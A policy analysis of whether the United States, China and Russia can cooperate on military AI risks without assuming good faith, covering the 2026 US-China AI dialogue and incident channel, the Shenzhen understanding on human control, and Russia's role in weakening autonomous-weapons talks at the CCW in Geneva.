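# US, Chinese and Russian cooperation on military AI risk without relying on good faith

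## The military AI risks the three powers share, and why good faith cannot be assumed

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets to autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The United States, China and Russia are all putting it into service to gain an advantage, but any of them could suffer from an accident, a misread signal or an unintended exchange of attacks at machine speed. No authority can make them keep their promises about it. The United States also cannot confirm its rivals' sincerity or prove its own, so it has to work out what it can arrange with them without relying on good faith.

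In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges data from hundreds of intelligence sources and ranks possible targets. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The US commander for the region said that AI had helped cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds.

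Both sides in the Ukraine war use drones with onboard AI. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose pilot picks a target and then lets go of the controls, leaving an onboard computer to fly the last 500 meters. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on December 2, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator.

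Diplomats usually discuss such systems in terms of human control, the requirement that a person, not a machine, makes a given military decision. How much control is enough is disputed. The Ukrainian pilot chooses the target but not the final approach. An officer working from a machine-made list may approve every strike but have almost no time to examine any of them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, raised this worry in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Either arrangement could pass for human control. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but outside that case the phrase has no agreed meaning. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared US-Chinese definition,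 so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

### How military AI could hurt all three

A military AI system can fail or do more than its commanders intended. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces part of this risk to training data. Machine learning needs many examples, but there are almost no real examples of some events that matter most to a military, above all a nuclear attack. AI has improved greatly since 2021, but those examples are still scarce. Competition increases the risk because a military that fears falling behind has a reason to cut testing short.

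The Iran war offers a disputed example. On its first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports cited by O'Connor attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the software contributed to the error. A similar mistake involving a Chinese or Russian site would have meant a strike on a nuclear power.

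Autonomy also makes mistakes harder to stop. The Ukrainian drone's makers value its autonomy because jamming barely affects the drone once the onboard computer has taken over. But operators may be unable to call back a weapon that needs no link to them, even after political leaders have agreed to stop fighting. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought after a treaty had ended the War of 1812 because word had not reached them.

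The second danger is that one side mistakes an accident or a harmless act for an attack. People already do this without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* took an Iranian airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. An autonomous system would add to the uncertainty, because the side under fire would also have to ask whether any human had ordered the act.

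That doubt would be most dangerous if it involved a nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals AsiaOne describes, considers an autonomous cyber system that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control, and then interferes with a rival's command network. The rival government might have only minutes to decide whether the other state had attacked it.

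CNAS concedes that leaders have never had perfect control over human forces either. It also acknowledges that AI could help states understand their rivals by improving intelligence collection and analysis. But this is more likely to help a state count an adversary's missiles than determine within minutes whether anyone authorized a particular intrusion.

Speed is the third danger. In Jiang's hypothetical example, a defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before either government understands what happened. The closest precedent CNAS offers is civilian. Algorithms have interacted in complex ways in financial markets, and even fairly simple programs have done so in other settings. A stock exchange can suspend trading while people work out what went wrong, but two rival militaries have no third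 party that can halt them both.

Each side would also find it hard to slow down on its own. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, once asked how Washington would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if those decisions were bad. Any of the three governments could ask the same question about the other two.

These dangers give each government a selfish reason to cooperate, which is more reliable than goodwill. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial US-Chinese talks on the subject, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. That interest has limits because work on safety may also help a rival field reliable weapons sooner, as Imbrie and Kania point out in a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

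### What good faith means and why nobody can guarantee it

Good faith is a state's sincere intention to do what it says in talks. A government without it can still gain from negotiating. It may stall by agreeing to one meeting after another while its programs continue. It may gather intelligence, since discussing how AI systems fail can reveal their weaknesses. It may sign a commitment expecting only the other side to honor it. It may also cheat in secret, which is easier with software than with missiles because inspectors cannot count software in satellite images.

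Americans often accuse Beijing of bad faith. Before a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, predicted flatly in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. China's stated position is that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, so a proposal to pair safety talks with export controls gives Beijing its own grounds for suspicion. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins" probably did not reassure anyone either.

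The same doubt applies to American principles. In 2020 the Pentagon committed to making its AI responsible, traceable and governable, among other things. CNAS warns that such statements seem insincere when conduct clearly contradicts them, and foreign governments can compare the Pentagon's principles with Minab and the unpublished inquiry.

The doubt would remain even if all three governments were sincere today, first because no higher authority can enforce their commitments. International relations scholars call this lack of a higher authority "anarchy," a term that does not imply disorder. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force against most states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such measures.

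Governments also cannot directly observe each other's intentions. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recounts that during the crisis over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone link set up for such moments, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. This is consistent with Beijing never having meant to use the line. It is also consistent with the explanation given by Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

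A failed meeting is weak evidence of what either government intended, because incompetence can also look like bad faith. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

A government's intentions can change even after others have judged them correctly. China suspended a series of military dialogues on unrelated subjects after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Leaders also change, and Biden left office two months after agreeing the nuclear statement with Xi. An agreement meant to last has to hold even if one party stops wanting it or comes under a new leader who never wanted it.

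### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Governments that distrust each other have two broad kinds of tools. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, non-binding step that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret or improves communication with that rival. Arms control consists of agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way of checking compliance.

The standard example of confidence-building is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments accepted that war might come, but wanted to make sure a misunderstanding didn't cause it. The hotline put no limits on weapons. New START, by contrast, was an arms control treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the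 Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, expresses doubt that anyone can rebuild that treaty system among three nuclear "peers". But it finds that concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside traditional arms control.

The two families overlap in practice. The list of confidence-building measures CNAS uses includes inspections and limits on military readiness as well as information exchange. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 usually counts as confidence-building, but it also restricted what captains could do by regulating dangerous maneuvers between warships.

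A government unsure of its rival should care most about how much it would lose if the rival cheated. If Washington gave up a class of AI weapon and Beijing or Moscow secretly kept theirs, the United States would discover its disadvantage in a war. If a rival merely ignores a hotline, Washington is roughly where it was before, unless it had come to depend on an answer or believed a false one. The benefits of such measures are correspondingly modest. Measures along the border between China and India did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but CNAS judges that they probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally held to earlier agreements and did not use firearms.

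Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies this distinction to the AI dialogue and incident-reporting channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. Writing in early November, before the next round of talks, she argues that it is more useful to see these arrangements as confidence-building. In her view they are not arms control, because they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or alter the balance of AI power between them, and they contain no means of enforcement or of verification (checking whether another state is keeping a promise).

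Some people want the dialogue to go further. McGuire has proposed seeking agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation and ask too much of it. This disagreement is about where the talks should go, and Lonergan's classification is still right as a description of what the two leaders agreed in September. The arrangements should therefore be judged by whether they help one government understand the other when something goes wrong, rather than by whether they slow anyone down.

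Governments also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Track II dialogues are talks between experts outside government who pass their results to officials. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019, and the proposals by Sisson and Jiang came from participants in it.

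### The order of the practical questions

A US official's first question is whether China would take part, and what evidence could show that. Russia needs a separate judgment because it is fighting a war in Ukraine and was not a party to the 2024 statement or the September arrangements. These judgments narrow what is worth asking for and from whom.

Washington can also act before anyone else agrees to anything. It can say publicly which dangers it believes all three powers share, though an insincere government could say the same without giving anything up. It can take steps that require it to give something up, which an insincere government would be less willing to copy. If talks produce a channel for AI incidents, officials have to settle what counts as an incident, who answers the call and how quickly. Before relying on any promise, they need to know how they would detect a breach and how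 they would respond.

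## Judging whether China would engage

Since 2023 China has agreed to official talks on AI with the United States at least four times, under two American presidents, and its officials have attended two sessions, so it would probably come to another meeting. It is harder to judge whether China would let the talks extend to its armed forces. The Chinese participants named in public accounts of the two sessions were all civilians, and the latest understanding on military AI is known only from one American official's account.

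### The record of official talks

In November 2023 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold formal talks about the risks and opportunities of AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The newsletter Geopolitechs read Beijing's account of the meeting and found very limited consensus and no agreement.

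The two delegations came from different parts of government. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led China's, with support from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the overall US-China relationship, much as it had seen climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing security risks. That would help explain the mismatched agendas Ryan Hass complained about.

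China seemed willing to continue the talks. After the US national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, met China's top foreign policy official, Wang Yi, in Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese press release pointed to a second round on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The Biden administration left office without holding one, although Biden and Xi did agree their statement on nuclear weapons that November. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of president, mainly because of how Washington had staffed the channel. Chinese officials could reasonably question whether the Americans were serious.

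The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed on a government dialogue, and The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then confirmed it. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo described the countries as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on governing the technology. Officials scheduled the first session for September, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first on AI under Trump.

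That session took place on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer took part. An expiring tariff truce topped their agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Economic officials ran this meeting, whereas diplomats and security officials had run the one in Geneva. The American side still used it to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

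### The American and Chinese texts of September

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from September 23 to 25. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the final night, and Beijing published its own list of eight outcomes the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which compare as follows.

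| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

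Both governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel, and neither promised to limit anything. Both wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to count the New York meeting as the first. The American deadline would allow a session before November, but the Chinese one would not. The Chinese-language version, in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), also sets the next meeting for November.

The difference in names is more instructive. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, although researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. Beijing's text the next day used "AI" throughout, and the Chinese-language version used the ordinary Chinese word for it. Although the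 label itself matters little, the White House had announced an agreement that Beijing did not follow in its own document. American officials should therefore look for a Chinese text before relying on a US account of anything more important. The names could also cause trouble if someone later argued that a fault in an ordinary targeting program was not a "super intelligence" incident.

Neither passage mentions armed forces. Beijing's list does include, separately from the eight outcomes, an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." The texts therefore treat AI incidents and military crises separately, and an accident involving a military AI system could fall under both arrangements or neither.

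The two sides also immediately disagreed about how far the dialogue should go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it must not drift toward global governance and that Washington rejected "a globalist scheme of control," according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In early October, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian took nearly the opposite view in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, where it wanted more countries to have a voice in the discussion. It also cited someone involved on the Chinese negotiating side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specifics in November.

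### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping the technology subject to human judgment.

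The understanding on military AI is public because Bessent described it on CNBC the day after the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

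These formulations differ in what they commit the two countries to. The first covers "any military decisions," which would include a drone choosing its target in the last seconds of flight. The restatement covers only the launch of a major operation, which few people expect any government to leave to software. "Involved" is also as vague as "human control," because an officer who turned a system on a week earlier could count as involved.

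The Chinese readout supports neither formulation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control." The agency attributes this to Xi alone, as a statement of what the countries should do, and does not mention military decisions. It does report a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Beijing was willing to record at least some agreements from the meeting.

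There are several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described and preferred to keep it private. Bessent may have given a military meaning to a general remark about human control. Or Chinese officials may have left the point out of a short summary that also had to cover trade and Taiwan. In May, the Foreign Ministry confirmed Bessent's account of the Beijing summit within days, and a similar confirmation now would resolve much of the uncertainty. As of November 28, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Until one does, US officials should treat Bessent's account as one participant's report of a conversation.

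By early December, there was also no public sign that the dialogue session due in November had taken place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as pending. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article on what the talks should cover next, also described the session as set for November. No report has since given a date, place or delegation. The governments may have met quietly, or may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, but the session was most likely delayed. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them an early chance to reschedule it.

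### What China says it wants

China's official language on military AI predates the current talks. In a 2021 position paper on regulating military uses of AI, Beijing listed the dangers as strategic miscalculation, damage to mutual trust, and escalation of conflicts, as Lonergan recounts. In June 2026, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation, and that weapons should remain under human control (Baptista and Chen, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Reuters, 2026). Xi used the phrase about human control at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen.

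Chinese officials have a reason to mean at least part of this, since they too could mistake an accident for an attack. A Tsinghua University scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina raises that danger. She calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work where both sides clearly share a risk, including common terminology and exercises in which each government rehearses its response to an AI accident.

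In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry handles intelligence and counterintelligence, instead stressed that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited the AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. That lesson gives him good reason to fear American military AI, but equally good reason to want China to have its own, and nothing in his reported remarks favors limits. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

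Lonergan notes that China sees the risks of AI in terms of the security of the regime and the Communist Party as well as international security. The Party insists on commanding the army, so it has strong reasons of its own to forbid a machine from starting a war, whatever Washington does. Americans may miss this motive, which makes China's interest in human control over the gravest decisions more believable. The same concern may make Beijing less open, because telling Washington that a Chinese system had escaped its operators' control would also mean admitting a failure by the leadership.

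Another clue is that AI is a formal part of the work of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. Chinese diplomats who know how states negotiate over dangerous weapons are therefore already responsible for AI. Washington spreads this work across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. But the Chinese department has not led either official session with the United States. The ministry's North America department led in Geneva, and a vice premier responsible for the economy led in New York. The choice of the vice premier is hard to attribute to Beijing alone, because Treasury Secretary Bessent had a leading role on the American side.

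### The hopeful reading and the sceptical one

On the hopeful reading, China is sincere. It fears miscalculation, has kept to the same position for five years, and has returned to the table after an American administration let the first channel lapse. Its experts have also been fairly candid about the limits. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. It argues that both sides should weigh the possible benefits of using AI there and look for red lines that each can accept. This candor supports the hopeful reading, because a government that wanted only applause would find it easier to have its experts call for a total ban.

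Sceptics can point to the same statement. If a leading Chinese institute thinks AI has a useful place in nuclear command, "human control" leaves room for a great deal of automation. Beijing has not tied the phrase to particular systems or decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether China is keeping to it. Nor can they learn from it which Chinese weapons can already select and attack a target without an operator. The sceptics' strongest argument is that China reveals so little about its forces, and Xi's warm language does not change that.

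The sceptical reading also suggests other motives for talking. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's approach to the May summit as an attempt to gain time and strategic space and head off new tariffs and export controls. That judgment covers the summit as a whole, but Beijing has since placed the AI dialogue inside the trade mechanism, where its negotiators could easily link AI to trade. China may also want the status, since talks between "two leading AI powers" confirm its rank. The talks also fit a wider campaign. Asia Times (2026) reported that China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

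Chinese commentators have their own doubts about Washington. According to Asia Times, they argued that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. They were partly right. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) show Trump resisting curbs on AI at both the September and November meetings while Xi called for human control. From the two presidents' words alone, a reader might conclude that Washington was the reluctant party.

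US and Chinese leaders have similar suspicions about warnings of AI risk. When prominent figures in the US industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of advanced AI this autumn, Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

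### Which facts tell between them

Evidence about whether China is sincere helps only if it is more likely in one case than the other, and much of what people cite fails that test. For example, a sincere government and an insincere one would both keep repeating China's language on human control, because doing so requires no concessions. Five years of consistency shows that the position is settled policy and more than an improvisation for one summit, but not that the Chinese military plans around it.

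China's behavior under pressure is somewhat better evidence. If Beijing were talking about AI only to win relief from export controls, the new chip restrictions would have given it a reason to drop AI from the Shenzhen agenda or demand a concession in return. Xi raised the subject anyway, and the Chinese readout does not tie it to chips. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because China was hosting the summit and had good reason to keep it friendly. Ng (2026) also reported, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, so Beijing may be pursuing relief elsewhere.

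It is also unclear how much relief Beijing wants. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under license, while trying to build their own. He has an obvious interest in saying US policy is working, and Chinese firms might order far more if Washington offered them a better chip. But if Beijing is investing in self-sufficiency, as the commentators in Asia Times also expect, it has less reason to feign interest in safety to get chips.

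The Yuyuan Tantian article gives some support to the hopeful reading. It calls for the two governments to define a "major risk," decide which incidents they must report and how quickly, and agree on what happens when one side fails to report. A government that meant to stall would normally want to avoid deadlines and penalties, since they would expose its stalling. But the article is not an official proposal. Its examples are AI models that escape control, and it does not ask the Chinese military to report anything.

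The Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention military decisions, which favors the sceptics. If Beijing mainly wanted credit for restraint, it could have gained some by publishing Bessent's formula, which China could hardly be caught violating. Its failure to do so is also some evidence against the status explanation. The omission fits better with a Chinese government that is unwilling to let civilian negotiators make public commitments about its forces, or that never thought it had made such a commitment.

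The missing November session is limited evidence about whether China would engage. Beijing could have postponed it in anger over chips, or either government could have been unprepared. American officials, for instance, had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel. A new date in December or January would suggest ordinary disorganization, whereas a Chinese demand to lift chip controls first would be strong evidence that Beijing was using the dialogue as a bargaining tool.

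The evidence supports limited confidence that China would engage. Its interest in avoiding an accidental war with the United States is almost certainly real, because that interest does not depend on goodwill toward Americans. Its willingness to discuss AI risk in general is well established. There is no good public evidence yet that it would accept questions about its own military systems, and its attendance at talks run by economic officials does not show that it would. Washington can reasonably keep meeting on this basis, but it should not exchange concessions for the meetings, whether on chips or on anything else it would regret giving up if the sceptics turned out to be right.

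### Signs of serious engagement

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, uses as its model an existing agreement under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries consult about safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren find that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get some practical or strategic value from taking part. The signs below apply those conditions to military AI. Chinese officials could use nearly all of them to judge the United States, which has not publicly named a Pentagon participant in the dialogue either.

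- Serving Chinese officers attend, with authority to answer questions. Retired officers already contribute to unofficial dialogues, where they can explain Chinese thinking but cannot commit the armed forces.
- Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding in a Chinese-language document that uses the word "military."
- The two governments publish matching definitions, in both languages, of a "major military action" and of what a human must do to count as "involved" in one.
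- The two militaries sign the crisis communication memorandum they promised in September, and its terms cover accidents involving AI.
- Chinese officials take part in an exercise built around a malfunctioning military system, including one in which the fault is Chinese.
- Sessions take place on a published schedule, and the next one goes ahead after a serious dispute over Taiwan, chips or an accident at sea. China suspended military dialogues in 2022, so a meeting that it kept during a crisis would be worth more than several held in calm periods.

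## Judging whether Russia would engage

Russia looks like a harder partner than China. At a UN conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, its diplomats blocked the agenda and then, in the final hours, refused a text that contained the word "negotiate." Russia also has no known AI dialogue like the one China joined in September. But Russia and the United States have had agreements on nuclear accidents for more than half a century, and some still apply. Russia will probably reject limits on autonomous weapons while it is fighting in Ukraine. It might accept a narrow measure on AI and nuclear command if the United States could find somewhere to discuss one.

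### The proposals before the Geneva conference

The CCW restricts particular kinds of weapon through protocols, separate agreements that bind the states that join them. Its members adopted the most recent one in 2003. In 2023 they asked an expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature," which left open whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

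A review conference in Geneva in November was due to decide what came next. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. On October 23, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

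Six days later the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. Russia and the United States voted no, alongside Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote supports Reuters' prediction, in Le Poidevin (2026), *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that both countries would resist binding negotiations.

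### How the text weakened

Russia's first objection concerned how observers speak at CCW meetings, not weapons. The European Union attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner," with an assurance that the whole observer segment would stop if any state complained. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* how two smaller CCW meetings held the week before the review conference ended without adopting their agendas because of this dispute. When the review conference opened on November 16, Russia blocked its agenda too, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

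Delegates eventually discussed the substance, much of it in private. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what followed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate," and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
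| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol," then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol," then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate," with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

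Although the 2:00 a.m. text no longer promised a treaty, Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions." Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. He may have been telling the truth, but a government that expects to be asked for a concession can also leave its diplomats without instructions on purpose, and the other delegations would have had no way to tell whether Russia had done so.

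Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of his account concerns a closed meeting. News organizations confirm the main facts. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) confirms the fight over the agenda and puts the final compromise at 4:30 a.m. Neither report says which delegation objected to which word, so that detail rests mainly on Løvold's account, though Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, also holds Russia responsible for blocking formal negotiations.

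Under the final mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. This mandate is slightly stronger than the previous one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. The group now has to draft the instrument itself, with an end date. The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, called that a "significant step forward." But Russia gave up nothing to allow it, because its diplomats can attend every session for two years and then refuse to adopt the result.

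### What the United States and China did

The United States is partly responsible for this outcome. It voted against the October resolution and then, NPR reports, proposed at the conference that states spend five years discussing only optional guidelines, which would have taken longer than the mandate the conference adopted. Løvold describes the American and Russian delegations as gradually weakening the text together, both in November and at an expert meeting in September. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the diluted agreement to opposition from arms-producing countries such as the United States and Russia.

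Washington did not support everything Russia did, and it objected to the Russian conditions on observers at one of the meetings the week before. In Løvold's account, Russia alone made the last two refusals. No one can know whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 a.m. text, because Russia objected and the United States never had to answer. An American official who cites Geneva as proof of Russian obstruction will probably hear about the five-year proposal in reply.

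China is much less visible in the record. It was not among the five states that voted no in October, and Løvold's account of the final night mentions no Chinese intervention. This doesn't show that China supports a strong treaty. In a 2022 paper to the CCW, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate with no human intervention at any stage, be impossible to stop once started, and be able to learn beyond what its makers expected, among other criteria. Few weapons that armies want to buy would meet that definition. A government with that position loses little with or without a treaty, and it can let Russia and the United States take the blame for the delay.

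### Russia's reasons and its interests

Russia gives three main reasons for refusing new rules. It argues that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. It has also said for years that states cannot regulate a category of weapons they have not agreed how to define. Finally, it argues that any discussion must take place by consensus, and in a working paper cited by Jurist it adds that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

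The first argument has some force. Commanders are already responsible for the legality of an attack, whatever weapon they use, and a rule that merely repeated this would add little. Most of the governments in Geneva reply that the people who wrote the existing laws were not thinking of machines that choose their own targets. The argument about definitions is weaker, because negotiators usually settle definitions while they negotiate, and requiring agreement on them first would keep talks from starting. Russia has an obvious reason to prefer a forum that works by consensus, since it can block any decision there. Some campaigners now want a treaty outside the CCW, like the one other governments negotiated on landmines in 1997. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but it could refuse to join.

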